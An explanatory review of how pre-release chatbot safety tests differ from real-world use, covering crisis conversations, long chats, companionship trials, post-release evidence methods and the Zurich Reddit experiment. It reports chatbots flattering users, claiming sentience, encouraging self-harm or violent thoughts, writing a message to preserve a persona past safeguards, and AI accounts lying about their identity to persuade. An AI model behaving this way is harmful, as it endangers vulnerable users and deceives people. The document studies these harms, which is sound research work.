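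OpenAI reports only relative reductions for real use, so a fall of 65% could mean that failures went from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The company estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Such rare conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. If a detector caught all 100 but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other messages, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. A measured improvement could then come mostly from conversations with people who weren't in crisis. Experts also don't always agree on what a good reply is. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

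All these figures describe the chatbot's replies. They don't measure whether anyone became calmer, called a helpline or was safe the next day. No matched comparison of laboratory and field results seems to exist for those outcomes.

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, many of whom came from a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

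When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts a third of the time.

These are not failure rates for ordinary users, because Moore and colleagues kept only logs with evidence of delusions. They also had no comparison group, so sycophancy may be nearly as common in long chats that did no harm. They collected the logs between September 2025 and January 2026, but many of the conversations may predate OpenAI's update, so the logs can't show whether the update worked. The logs are mainly useful to testers because they show how these conversations develop, and the conversations are far longer than most tests.

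### Why long conversations differ from short tests

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text it has been given, which normally includes the conversation so far. In a short test, that text is little more than the company's instructions and one or two worrying messages. After 200 messages, most of it is the conversation, including the chatbot's own replies. If the chatbot has agreed many times that the neighbours are spying on the user, agreeing again best fits the pattern. Its safety training then has to counteract that pattern as well as the latest message.

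Models can also take in only a limited amount of text, so the software may cut or summarise the oldest part of a long chat. A user might mention suicidal thoughts early on, then much later ask a question about medication that looks harmless without the earlier message.

Delusions can build up so gradually that no single message looks alarming, so a safeguard that checks messages one at a time will miss them. Researchers have the same problem. Moore and colleagues used a model to label the messages in their logs, and it received only the three preceding messages as context for each one.

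A long conversation also has more opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI calls long conversations a "particularly challenging setting" and reports that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult ones. It doesn't say whether that means 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If each reply had a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a 20-reply conversation would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. In practice, failures probably cluster, because the model bases each new reply on the conversation so far, including any bad replies.

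Real users also choose how long to talk. In the logs, declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience appeared much more often in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages might prolong conversations or result from their length. A tester can pad a conversation to 200 messages and reproduce the technical effects of length on the model, but not the attachment of someone who chose to write that much.

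Starting a new chat doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One user in the logs asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into successive conversations, revising it along the way. A test that starts with an empty chat would miss this.

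## Free choice and repeated use over weeks

People decide whether and when to use a released chatbot, and many return to it daily. A laboratory study that assigns each participant a single session removes the choice and the repetition. In the persuasion research, choice mattered mainly because few people chose to have the conversation. In research on emotional support, loneliness and dependence, it also matters who chooses to use a chatbot and how weeks of use affect them.

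### How choice changes an average

Suppose that 30% of people would choose to use a chatbot for company and would gain 10 points of well-being on a 100-point scale, while the other 70% would rather not use one and would lose 2 points if they had to. A study that assigns everyone to talk to the chatbot would find an average gain of just 1.6 points.

30% × 10 points − 70% × 2 points = 1.6 points

After release, only the 30% use the chatbot, and they gain 10 points on average. The population effect is therefore 3 points, which is higher than the laboratory figure of 1.6 because the people who would have lost out don't use it. Multiplying the laboratory figure by the share of users, as in the prediction chain, would give only about 0.5 points. The laboratory figure is right only for a product that people can't avoid, such as a chatbot that replaces a helpline.

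Comparing users with non-users after release can be even more misleading. Suppose the people who choose the chatbot start with a well-being score of 40 and everyone else starts at 60. If the chatbot raises its users' scores by 10 points, they still score 10 points below the others, and a researcher who surveys both groups only at that point might wrongly conclude that the chatbot lowered well-being. This problem is called self-selection because people choose which group they are in.

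Researchers can account for self-selection by asking people which option they would choose, then randomly assigning them to one regardless of their answer. They can then estimate the effect separately for people who want the chatbot and people who don't.

### Emotional support from an AI or a person

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*. They first surveyed 229 people, who recalled a recent emotional experience, rated what they would expect from discussing it with an AI or a person, and chose between the two.

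Two experiments then added a five-minute text chat. After participants had chosen, the researchers randomly assigned them to chat with an AI or another participant, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. AI and human listeners got the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The main analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience, about 65% of whom had chosen the AI.

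Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a 7-point scale than those who got a person. They also enjoyed the conversation more and felt more empathy from their partner. Among people who had chosen a person, the AI had a smaller advantage in satisfaction (0.52 points) and no detectable advantage in empathy or enjoyment, so the paper's title is slightly too strong. Averaged over everybody, the AI's lead in satisfaction would be about one point, which is too low for people who chose the AI and too high for people who chose a person.

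A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI, so the difference doesn't seem to come from what the AI wrote. But the experiments don't show that being able to choose improves support, because the researchers randomly assigned participants' partners, not their preferences. People who prefer an AI may just like the way it writes.

The human listeners were also untrained strangers, who wrote about 15 words per message compared with the AI's 57. A friend or therapist might have done much better. The randomisation was imperfect because the software gave people an AI partner if no human one became available within three minutes.

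The most relevant result depends on the product. A company that adds an optional support chatbot should look mainly at people who chose the AI. A clinic that offers a chatbot because it has no therapists available should look at people who wanted a person and got an AI.

Talking to the AI also made people more likely to want an AI partner next time, whichever partner they had originally wanted. In Shi and colleagues' study, 70.1% of participants who had talked to the AI said they would rather talk to an AI than a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The share of people who would choose a chatbot can therefore grow after release, although a preference stated minutes after a conversation may not last.

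### A month of daily ChatGPT use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in both a randomised trial and real usage data. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

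Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. By the end they were very slightly less lonely, but they also socialised very slightly less with other people. The trial had no control group, so holidays or a change of season could have caused both changes.

People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their earlier answers. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and feeling distressed without it. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended during the month might have become lonelier and chatted more for that reason.

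In the same trial, Shi and colleagues found that the share of participants who would choose a chatbot for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The researchers had assigned conversation topics at random. The preference for AI rose by about 12 percentage points among people with personal topics and 10 points among those with a free choice, but fell by 1 point among those with non-personal topics. Daily use alone therefore doesn't seem to make people want to confide in a chatbot. These are survey answers, though, and may not match whom people turn to when they have a problem.

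*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compares the trial with ordinary use. The researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users, and 4,076 people from the two groups answered a survey.

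| Question | 28-day trial | Ordinary ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Did loneliness change? | Slightly lower on average, but higher among heavy users | Not measured, although classifiers looked for lonely language |
| Did heavy users show more dependence? | Yes | Yes, but the survey differences were small |
| Who had emotional conversations? | Mostly heavier users | Mostly a small group, even among heavy users |
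| Were voice conversations more emotional than text? | No clear sign of it | Yes, with most cues 3 to 10 times as common |

In both the trial and the usage data, a small number of people account for much of the emotional use. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never showed most of the cues, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Neither source can show whether heavy use makes people dependent or dependent people use ChatGPT more.

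The usage data and the trial gave different results for voice, which is a good example of self-selection. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A company with only the usage data might remove its voice mode to make conversations less emotional, but the trial gives little reason to think that would work.

The trial probably understates emotional use, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because most such use is voluntary and many participants had to discuss assigned topics. Timing also matters, because someone who opens a chatbot when they can't sleep is in a different state from a participant completing a daily task after lunch.

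### Taking AI away

Nearly half of the trial's participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so the trial did not test the effect of introducing people to AI. Zhao and colleagues came closer to comparing life with and without AI in an experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

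Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw other people in person more often, with no detectable change in working time, mood or general well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result doesn't describe people giving up an AI companion. Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

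The effect on loneliness is small and only just statistically significant. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying away from AI, compared with $5.71 for the others. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Part of the difference in loneliness could be due to lonelier people dropping out more often in one group, although an analysis that adjusted for drop-out gave similar results.

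Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This is evidence that the effect persisted, but not that it grew, since only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up. Participants could use AI again by then, and the 14-day group reported using it less than the one-day group. However, there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared. People may have formed new habits during the break, such as asking a colleague first.

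Taking AI away from established users and giving it to new ones needn't have equal and opposite effects. Over two years, someone may gradually stop asking colleagues for help because ChatGPT is quicker. Blocking ChatGPT makes them ask again the same day, but two weeks of access might not be long enough for a new user to stop asking. The results fit this explanation, since loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts longer. It did not fall more among people who used AI for longer each day.

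A break can also have effects of its own. Taking part in an experiment about how they spend their time may make people pay more attention to it, and installing a chatbot wouldn't have the opposite effect.

Zhao and colleagues also included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This probably excluded many who were strongly attached to it, including some of the people a safety team might worry about most. And because the extension blocked all the major assistants, the result is weak evidence of what would happen if one company withdrew its chatbot, since its users could switch to another.

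### Novelty and habituation

A novelty effect is a response that occurs because something is new. Habituation is the weakening of a response with repetition. Nearly 70% of participants in the 28-day trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the trial, so novelty may explain some of their reactions to it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's reactions to an AI changed over four weeks. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and showed personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and either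 emotional or political topics.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and came to like the colder ones more.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness when conversations ended rose in every group, and rose faster with the warmer versions. After the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also expressed about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. In a separate study of 1,506 people who each had one conversation, the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in companionship a month later.

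A one-session test would therefore have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot over time and missed how attached they would become. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on preferences from single interactions, when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing. Using the warmer versions for four weeks had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health compared with using the colder ones.

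However, the study itself may have caused some of the attachment. Sadness increased mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. A released product has no scheduled last day, although its users can face a similar loss when a company retires a model.

Some reactions to AI can strengthen with repeated use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a three-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. Those with the affirming AI felt more understood by it from the start, and this feeling grew over the trial, even though the AI had no memory of earlier sessions.

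In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, people came to feel less understood by the AI. The studies used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference. A forecaster can't assume that the appeal of a friendly chatbot will wear off.

People who used the affirming AI were also less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. The effect might be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do more damage there.

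Free choice could increase the number of people affected, because more users might choose the affirming AI than a trial with equal groups would assign to it. In a separate experiment, 500 people talked with each of the three AIs, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the affirming one. But they chose after only three exchanges with each AI, before any novelty had worn off.

None of these trials kept people in their assigned conditions for as long as the eight-week persuasion experiment did, so they can't show whether the effects would eventually level off.

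### Drop-out

Drop-out can create a trend even when no individual user changes. Suppose half of a chatbot's users always rate it 80 out of 100 and the other half always rate it 40. If half of the remaining dissatisfied users leave each week and the satisfied users all stay, the average rating rises from 60 to 67 after one week and 72 after two. The company might mistakenly conclude that people grow to like the product.

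Long studies can lose many of their participants. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of those 439 had stopped using the platform. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, so a later survey of current users would overrepresent them.

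At the follow-up, people who engaged more with the chatbot had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people. But Zhang and colleagues measured all three in the same survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were unhappy, rather than become unhappy because of it. How the other 743 people were doing is unknown.

The 28-day ChatGPT trial enrolled 2,539 people and kept 981. Shi and colleagues explain that it excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or surveys or who barely used the chatbot. The results therefore describe people who were willing to chat nearly every day for a month, and may miss bad experiences that made others give up.

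Paying people to stay reduces this problem but makes the study less like deployment. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished, which makes the comparison between versions fairer. But some of the people in the twentieth session would probably have quit much earlier if they had been using the chatbot for their own purposes. A company might therefore see less habituation among its remaining users than the trial found, because bored users would already have left.

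### Model updates during a study

The longer a study lasts, the more likely the company is to change its product before the study ends. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by modifying an open model themselves, and the trial of affirming AI used a fixed version of GPT-4o. Researchers who study a live product usually can't do either.

A company might make its chatbot less flattering halfway through a four-week trial that compares text with voice. If both groups get the update, the comparison is still fair, but the result averages over two versions of the chatbot. Anyone looking only at how ratings changed over time might mistake the update's effect for habituation. In a deactivation experiment, the update would reach only the people still using AI, so it could change the difference between the groups.

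An update can also affect users emotionally. In the ChatGPT survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than other users at changes to the chatbot's voice or personality.

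## How to collect evidence after release

A company that is about to update its chatbot can estimate the update's effects by giving it to a random half of its users first and comparing them with the rest. Once everyone has the update, that comparison is no longer possible, and researchers have to use methods that are worse at establishing cause. The table lists the main methods, starting with the best at establishing cause.

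| Method | Who can run it | Cost | Main bias | How the bias shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised rollout | The company, or a business that builds on its model | Little money, but some users get the worse version | The company picks the outcomes and the end date | Results cover sales or ratings over a few weeks, and nothing on harm |
| Research chatbot for volunteers | Any well-funded team | Weeks of payments to participants | Volunteers know that researchers are watching | People use the chatbot about as much as the study requires |
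| Natural experiment in logs | Anyone who has the logs | Very little | Hidden differences between the conversations compared | The estimate moves when analysts adjust for more |
| Data donation | Any team | Payments and secure storage | Only some people will share their chats | Donors differ from a representative sample of users |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of company logs | The company, and outsiders it lets in | Months of review | Mislabelled conversations that nobody can read | Categories change when the question is reworded |
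| Incident reports | Anyone | Almost nothing | People report dramatic cases | Reports rise after news coverage |

### Randomised rollouts

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports an unusually large rollout that randomized what visitors to 100 shopping sites saw for 153 days. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, 10% of visitors got no sales agent, 30% got human chat and the rest got one of two AI agents. Both AI agents had the same chat window, greeting and AI disclosure, so any difference in sales between them should come from the model.

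Before the experiment, the researchers ran an A/A test, which compares two groups that get the same thing. Any difference beyond chance points to a fault in the randomisation or the record-keeping. Of the 100 sites, 98 passed.

Even with a well-run rollout, a company can draw the wrong conclusion if it looks at the wrong outcome. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day test of a new customer support agent, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Customers contacted the company again within 24 hours in 21.9% of cases with the new agent and 25.6% with the old bot, yet they rated the new agent slightly lower. Ratings alone would therefore have favored the old bot. Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure. The gap narrowed from 5.2 percentage points after 48 hours to 2.9 after five days, so some of the new agent's customers may just have taken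 longer to come back.

Companies also tend to end their tests early. Alibaba's test of an AI assistant for service agents, which Ni and colleagues analysed, ended after four weeks, and every agent got the assistant the next day. This left no comparison group, so nobody can say whether the effects lasted. Withholding the assistant from a small random group for a few more months would have solved this.

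Some things are hard to randomise. A business that builds on another company's model can't adjust how often the model refuses, as Kireyev points out, and switching models changes quality, speed and price at the same time.

### Volunteers and natural experiments

Outside researchers can run randomized experiments by giving volunteers a chatbot to use in daily life, as Kalla did for eight weeks. They control which version people use and can survey them afterwards. The main obstacle is money. At an illustrative $40 per participant per week, a study of 1,000 people would cost $320,000 over eight weeks.

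Study instructions can also make people's use of a product artificial. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, participants got daily reminders, as Shi and colleagues explain, and chatted for barely longer than the required minimum. That reflects the instructions more than how much people want to talk to ChatGPT. Paying people to answer surveys, whether or not they chat, would leave them freer to ignore the product. It would still miss people who refuse to let researchers log their conversations, and Mitchell and colleagues note that studies of this kind are biased towards those who agree.

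Natural experiments avoid both problems because the conversations have already happened. Labelling the data for Kireyev's comparison of refused and answered requests costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or $9 for 30,000. But it is hard to know how much evidence the logs contain, because a few persistent users can produce thousands of conversations that aren't independent of each other. For one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, accounting for repeat users made the standard error more than six times as large, so treating every conversation as a separate person would have greatly overstated the precision of the result.

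### Donated conversations

ChatGPT users can export their whole history and give it to researchers, so a study doesn't need OpenAI's agreement. People in the European Union also have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study that collected histories this way.

People can donate chats they had before they heard of the study, so the study can't have changed how they behaved in them, although they could delete embarrassing chats before exporting. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, some from December 2022. Researchers can also ask donors questions about their own records. Cheng and colleagues did this and found that few people knew what they mostly used AI for.

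The donors in those four countries were paid workers on a crowdsourcing site, not a representative sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the same panel, adds that the data miss people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini.

Willingness to donate may skew a sample less than how researchers find potential donors. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared donors with non-donors among established ChatGPT users. The typical donor had 0.252 conversations a day and the typical non-donor 0.259. But 48% of the eligible donors were American, compared with 24% of a larger survey sample, so much of the selection had happened before anyone was asked to donate.

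Donation also poses a privacy risk that removing names doesn't eliminate, because what people write can reveal a lot about them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this problem in donated histories.

### Company logs that nobody reads

AI companies hold far more conversations than people will ever donate to researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes letting three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and how common each one was.

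The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The Oxford group's early results show that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, but logs don't show which caused which.

The method protects privacy well. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But the method makes mistakes hard to find, because nobody can check a category against the conversations in it. The outside groups practised on WildChat, the public collection, where they could read every conversation. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data.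 Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

Questions about harm are especially risky. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The results will then exaggerate both how often things go wrong and how badly.

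### Incident reports

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and anyone can submit one. The reports can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is, because nobody reports ordinary conversations and one incident can generate several reports. For a harm that affects one user in ten thousand, a report may be the only evidence until much larger studies are done, and testers can use it to decide what to look for.

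### Why real data can still mislead

Real conversations are better evidence of what people do than role-plays are, but somebody still has to select, label and count them.

Companies decide which figures to publish. In Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says of this information, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Even accurate figures can give a false impression. A company can measure ten outcomes and report only the three that improved, or report a 65% reduction without giving the baseline.

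Conversation-level statistics also underrepresent users who leave. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 100 users have one bad conversation and quit, while the other 50 stay and have 100 good conversations each. About 1% of the conversations are bad, but half of the users had one. An analyst should report the share of users affected as well as the share of conversations.

People who never use chatbots don't appear in the logs, and they are rare in laboratory studies too. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) reports that under 5% of 500 Americans recruited through a research website had never used a chatbot, compared with 66% nationally at the time. A laboratory study and a set of logs can therefore agree and both be wrong about a product's next users. Public logs are skewed further because they include many enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the size of his estimates to consumer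 products.

User ratings have a different problem because they reward whatever pleases people. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions) favoured an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be far too flattering.

### How a classifier exaggerates a rare behaviour

No one can read a million conversations, so companies use classifiers to label them. Suppose that a chatbot encourages a delusion in one conversation in every 1,000. The company's classifier catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

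| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged a delusion | 1,000 | 900 |
| Didn't | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The apparent rate is 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%, and only 8% of the flagged conversations are real cases. Even a decent classifier can produce this result, because ordinary conversations outnumber harmful ones so heavily that wrongly flagging 1% of them creates far more false positives than there are real cases.

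The same errors can hide an improvement. If an update halves the number of real cases to 500, the classifier will flag 450 of them and 9,995 false positives, a total of 10,445. The apparent rate falls by 4%, although the true rate has fallen by 50%.

An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

(1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

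The corrected estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the company thinks that rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%. To measure the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 ordinary conversations by hand.

Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. Of 500, about 41 would be real cases, which implies roughly 900 among all 10,890 flagged. This estimate leaves out the 100 cases the classifier missed, but it is much closer to the truth than the flagged total. However, someone has to read the conversations, which privacy-preserving tools are built to prevent.

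### The Reddit experiment

Researchers who want field evidence without a company's help may be tempted to experiment on people without asking them. The best-known case took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. Members post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there under invented usernames. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply, according to their summary of the study, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A generic reply drew only on the post. A personalised one also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher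 reviewed every reply before it was posted.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, the third kind 9% and human replies 3%. From these rates, the researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

The random assignment doesn't support that conclusion, because it only compared the three kinds of AI reply with each other. It showed that personalisation made no detectable difference. The human figure includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however hastily, whereas each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts. The AI also skipped posts that required recent knowledge. There was no control group of posts without AI replies, so some people who gave the AI a delta might otherwise have given one to somebody else.

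Missing data are another problem. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had since been deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies annoyed them, the success rates are too high.

The AI also lied about itself. *How Far Did They Go?* found that 43% of the 1,532 comments later released claimed a personal identity or background. The release doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so nobody can work out how much the lies helped. That makes the experiment a poor guide to an assistant that admits to being an AI. It is more relevant to covert influence campaigns, although members of this forum, unlike most targets of such campaigns, had asked for counterarguments.

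The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told members in April. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said they would have refused permission. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee.

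*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the committee had already called the study "exceptionally" challenging. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that the university holds the researchers responsible because the lead researcher left the university before the experiment began.

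The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the study had yielded important insights at minimal risk. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

### For and against experiments without consent

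The best argument for the experiment is that people may behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and a malicious campaign wouldn't warn them. It is less clear how much a warning matters, because the two disclosure studies described earlier had conflicting results.

Critics objected to the risk to the forum as well as to individuals. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. A consent form can't address this harm, because it affects everyone who uses the forum, including people who never saw an AI reply.

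American research rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*). These rules didn't bind a Swiss team, but they are a useful test of its study. The team's invented stories of sexual assault, aimed at people whose ethnicity and politics a model had inferred, are hard to describe as minimal risk.

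Sen and colleagues also draw on medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. Researchers planning one have to show that no other method would answer the question. The Zurich team had alternatives, though all of them had drawbacks. Foote and colleagues worked with Reddit moderators and invited people to take part, but few responded. Kalla tested covert persuasion on people who were already taking part in a study. Researchers could also ask volunteers to consent to possibly meeting undisclosed AI over the next few months, and reveal the details at the end. Most volunteers would probably stop looking out for it before the study ended.

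Companies often run experiments without specific consent. Tern didn't tell users that it was varying its travel chatbot's tone, but they had chosen to open the chatbot and got a slightly different version of what they expected. Members of r/changemyview thought they were talking to people, which the forum's rules required. Waiving consent seems defensible for experiments like Tern's, but not for ones like the experiment on r/changemyview.

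### What outside researchers can get in 2026

Most access to usage data still depends on companies choosing to grant it. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the American digital rights group CDT, suggested sharing chat logs through data clean rooms, where researchers can analyse data without taking them away. Anthropic's pilot takes a similar approach, and the company believes it was the first to let outsiders run public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

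Anthropic could review its partners' work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but it couldn't block a finding for being unflattering. However, the company chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and left out business customers. In each study, it removed or edited results covering up to about 4% of the conversations, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. Each study used a separate sample, so researchers couldn't follow the same users over time. Anthropic found the process slow and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

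European law may soon provide a firmer basis for collecting evidence. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*) and has until about the end of the year to comply.

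Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request non-public data from designated services to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. A national regulator must first vet the researchers, checking among other things that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

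It is unclear how much this will reveal about conversations with ChatGPT, which are far more private than posts on a social network. Regulators might approve only aggregate figures. The right also doesn't extend to chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated, and it covers data but not experiments.

Reddit received its own designation on the same day. Vetted researchers who want to study covert AI accounts could therefore ask Reddit for its records of existing accounts instead of creating their own. Those records might show how many people replied to the accounts, but without random assignment they would be weak evidence that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

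## What a pre-deployment safety evaluation can support

A company tests a chatbot before release to find out whether releasing it is safe, but most tests establish something narrower. They may show that the chatbot can affect people in some way, or how it usually behaves, without showing that harm in use will stay below an acceptable level.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can a laboratory study provide it? |
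|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can talk people into a bad investment | A randomised comparison with people who didn't have the conversation | Yes |
| The chatbot rarely encourages delusions | Its replies in a representative sample of the situations users create | Only if the test conversations resemble real ones |
| Fewer than 1 user in 10,000 will come to serious harm each week | Who uses it, how often and for how long, and what happens to them | No, though it can inform the estimate |

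Laboratory studies are best at showing what a system can do. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the United States and India. The researchers instructed AI models to manipulate participants, for example in simulated investment decisions and choices between dietary supplements. They measured efficacy (whether the AI changed people's minds) separately from propensity (how often it tried manipulative tactics). The models were most manipulative when the researchers explicitly told them to be.

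Even a claim about what a model can do applies only to the situations tested. The AI was least effective in the health domain, and success in one domain didn't predict success in another.

A well-run experiment can show that a model is able to manipulate people, but a failure to manipulate them is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the researchers may have written a poor prompt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a capability as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

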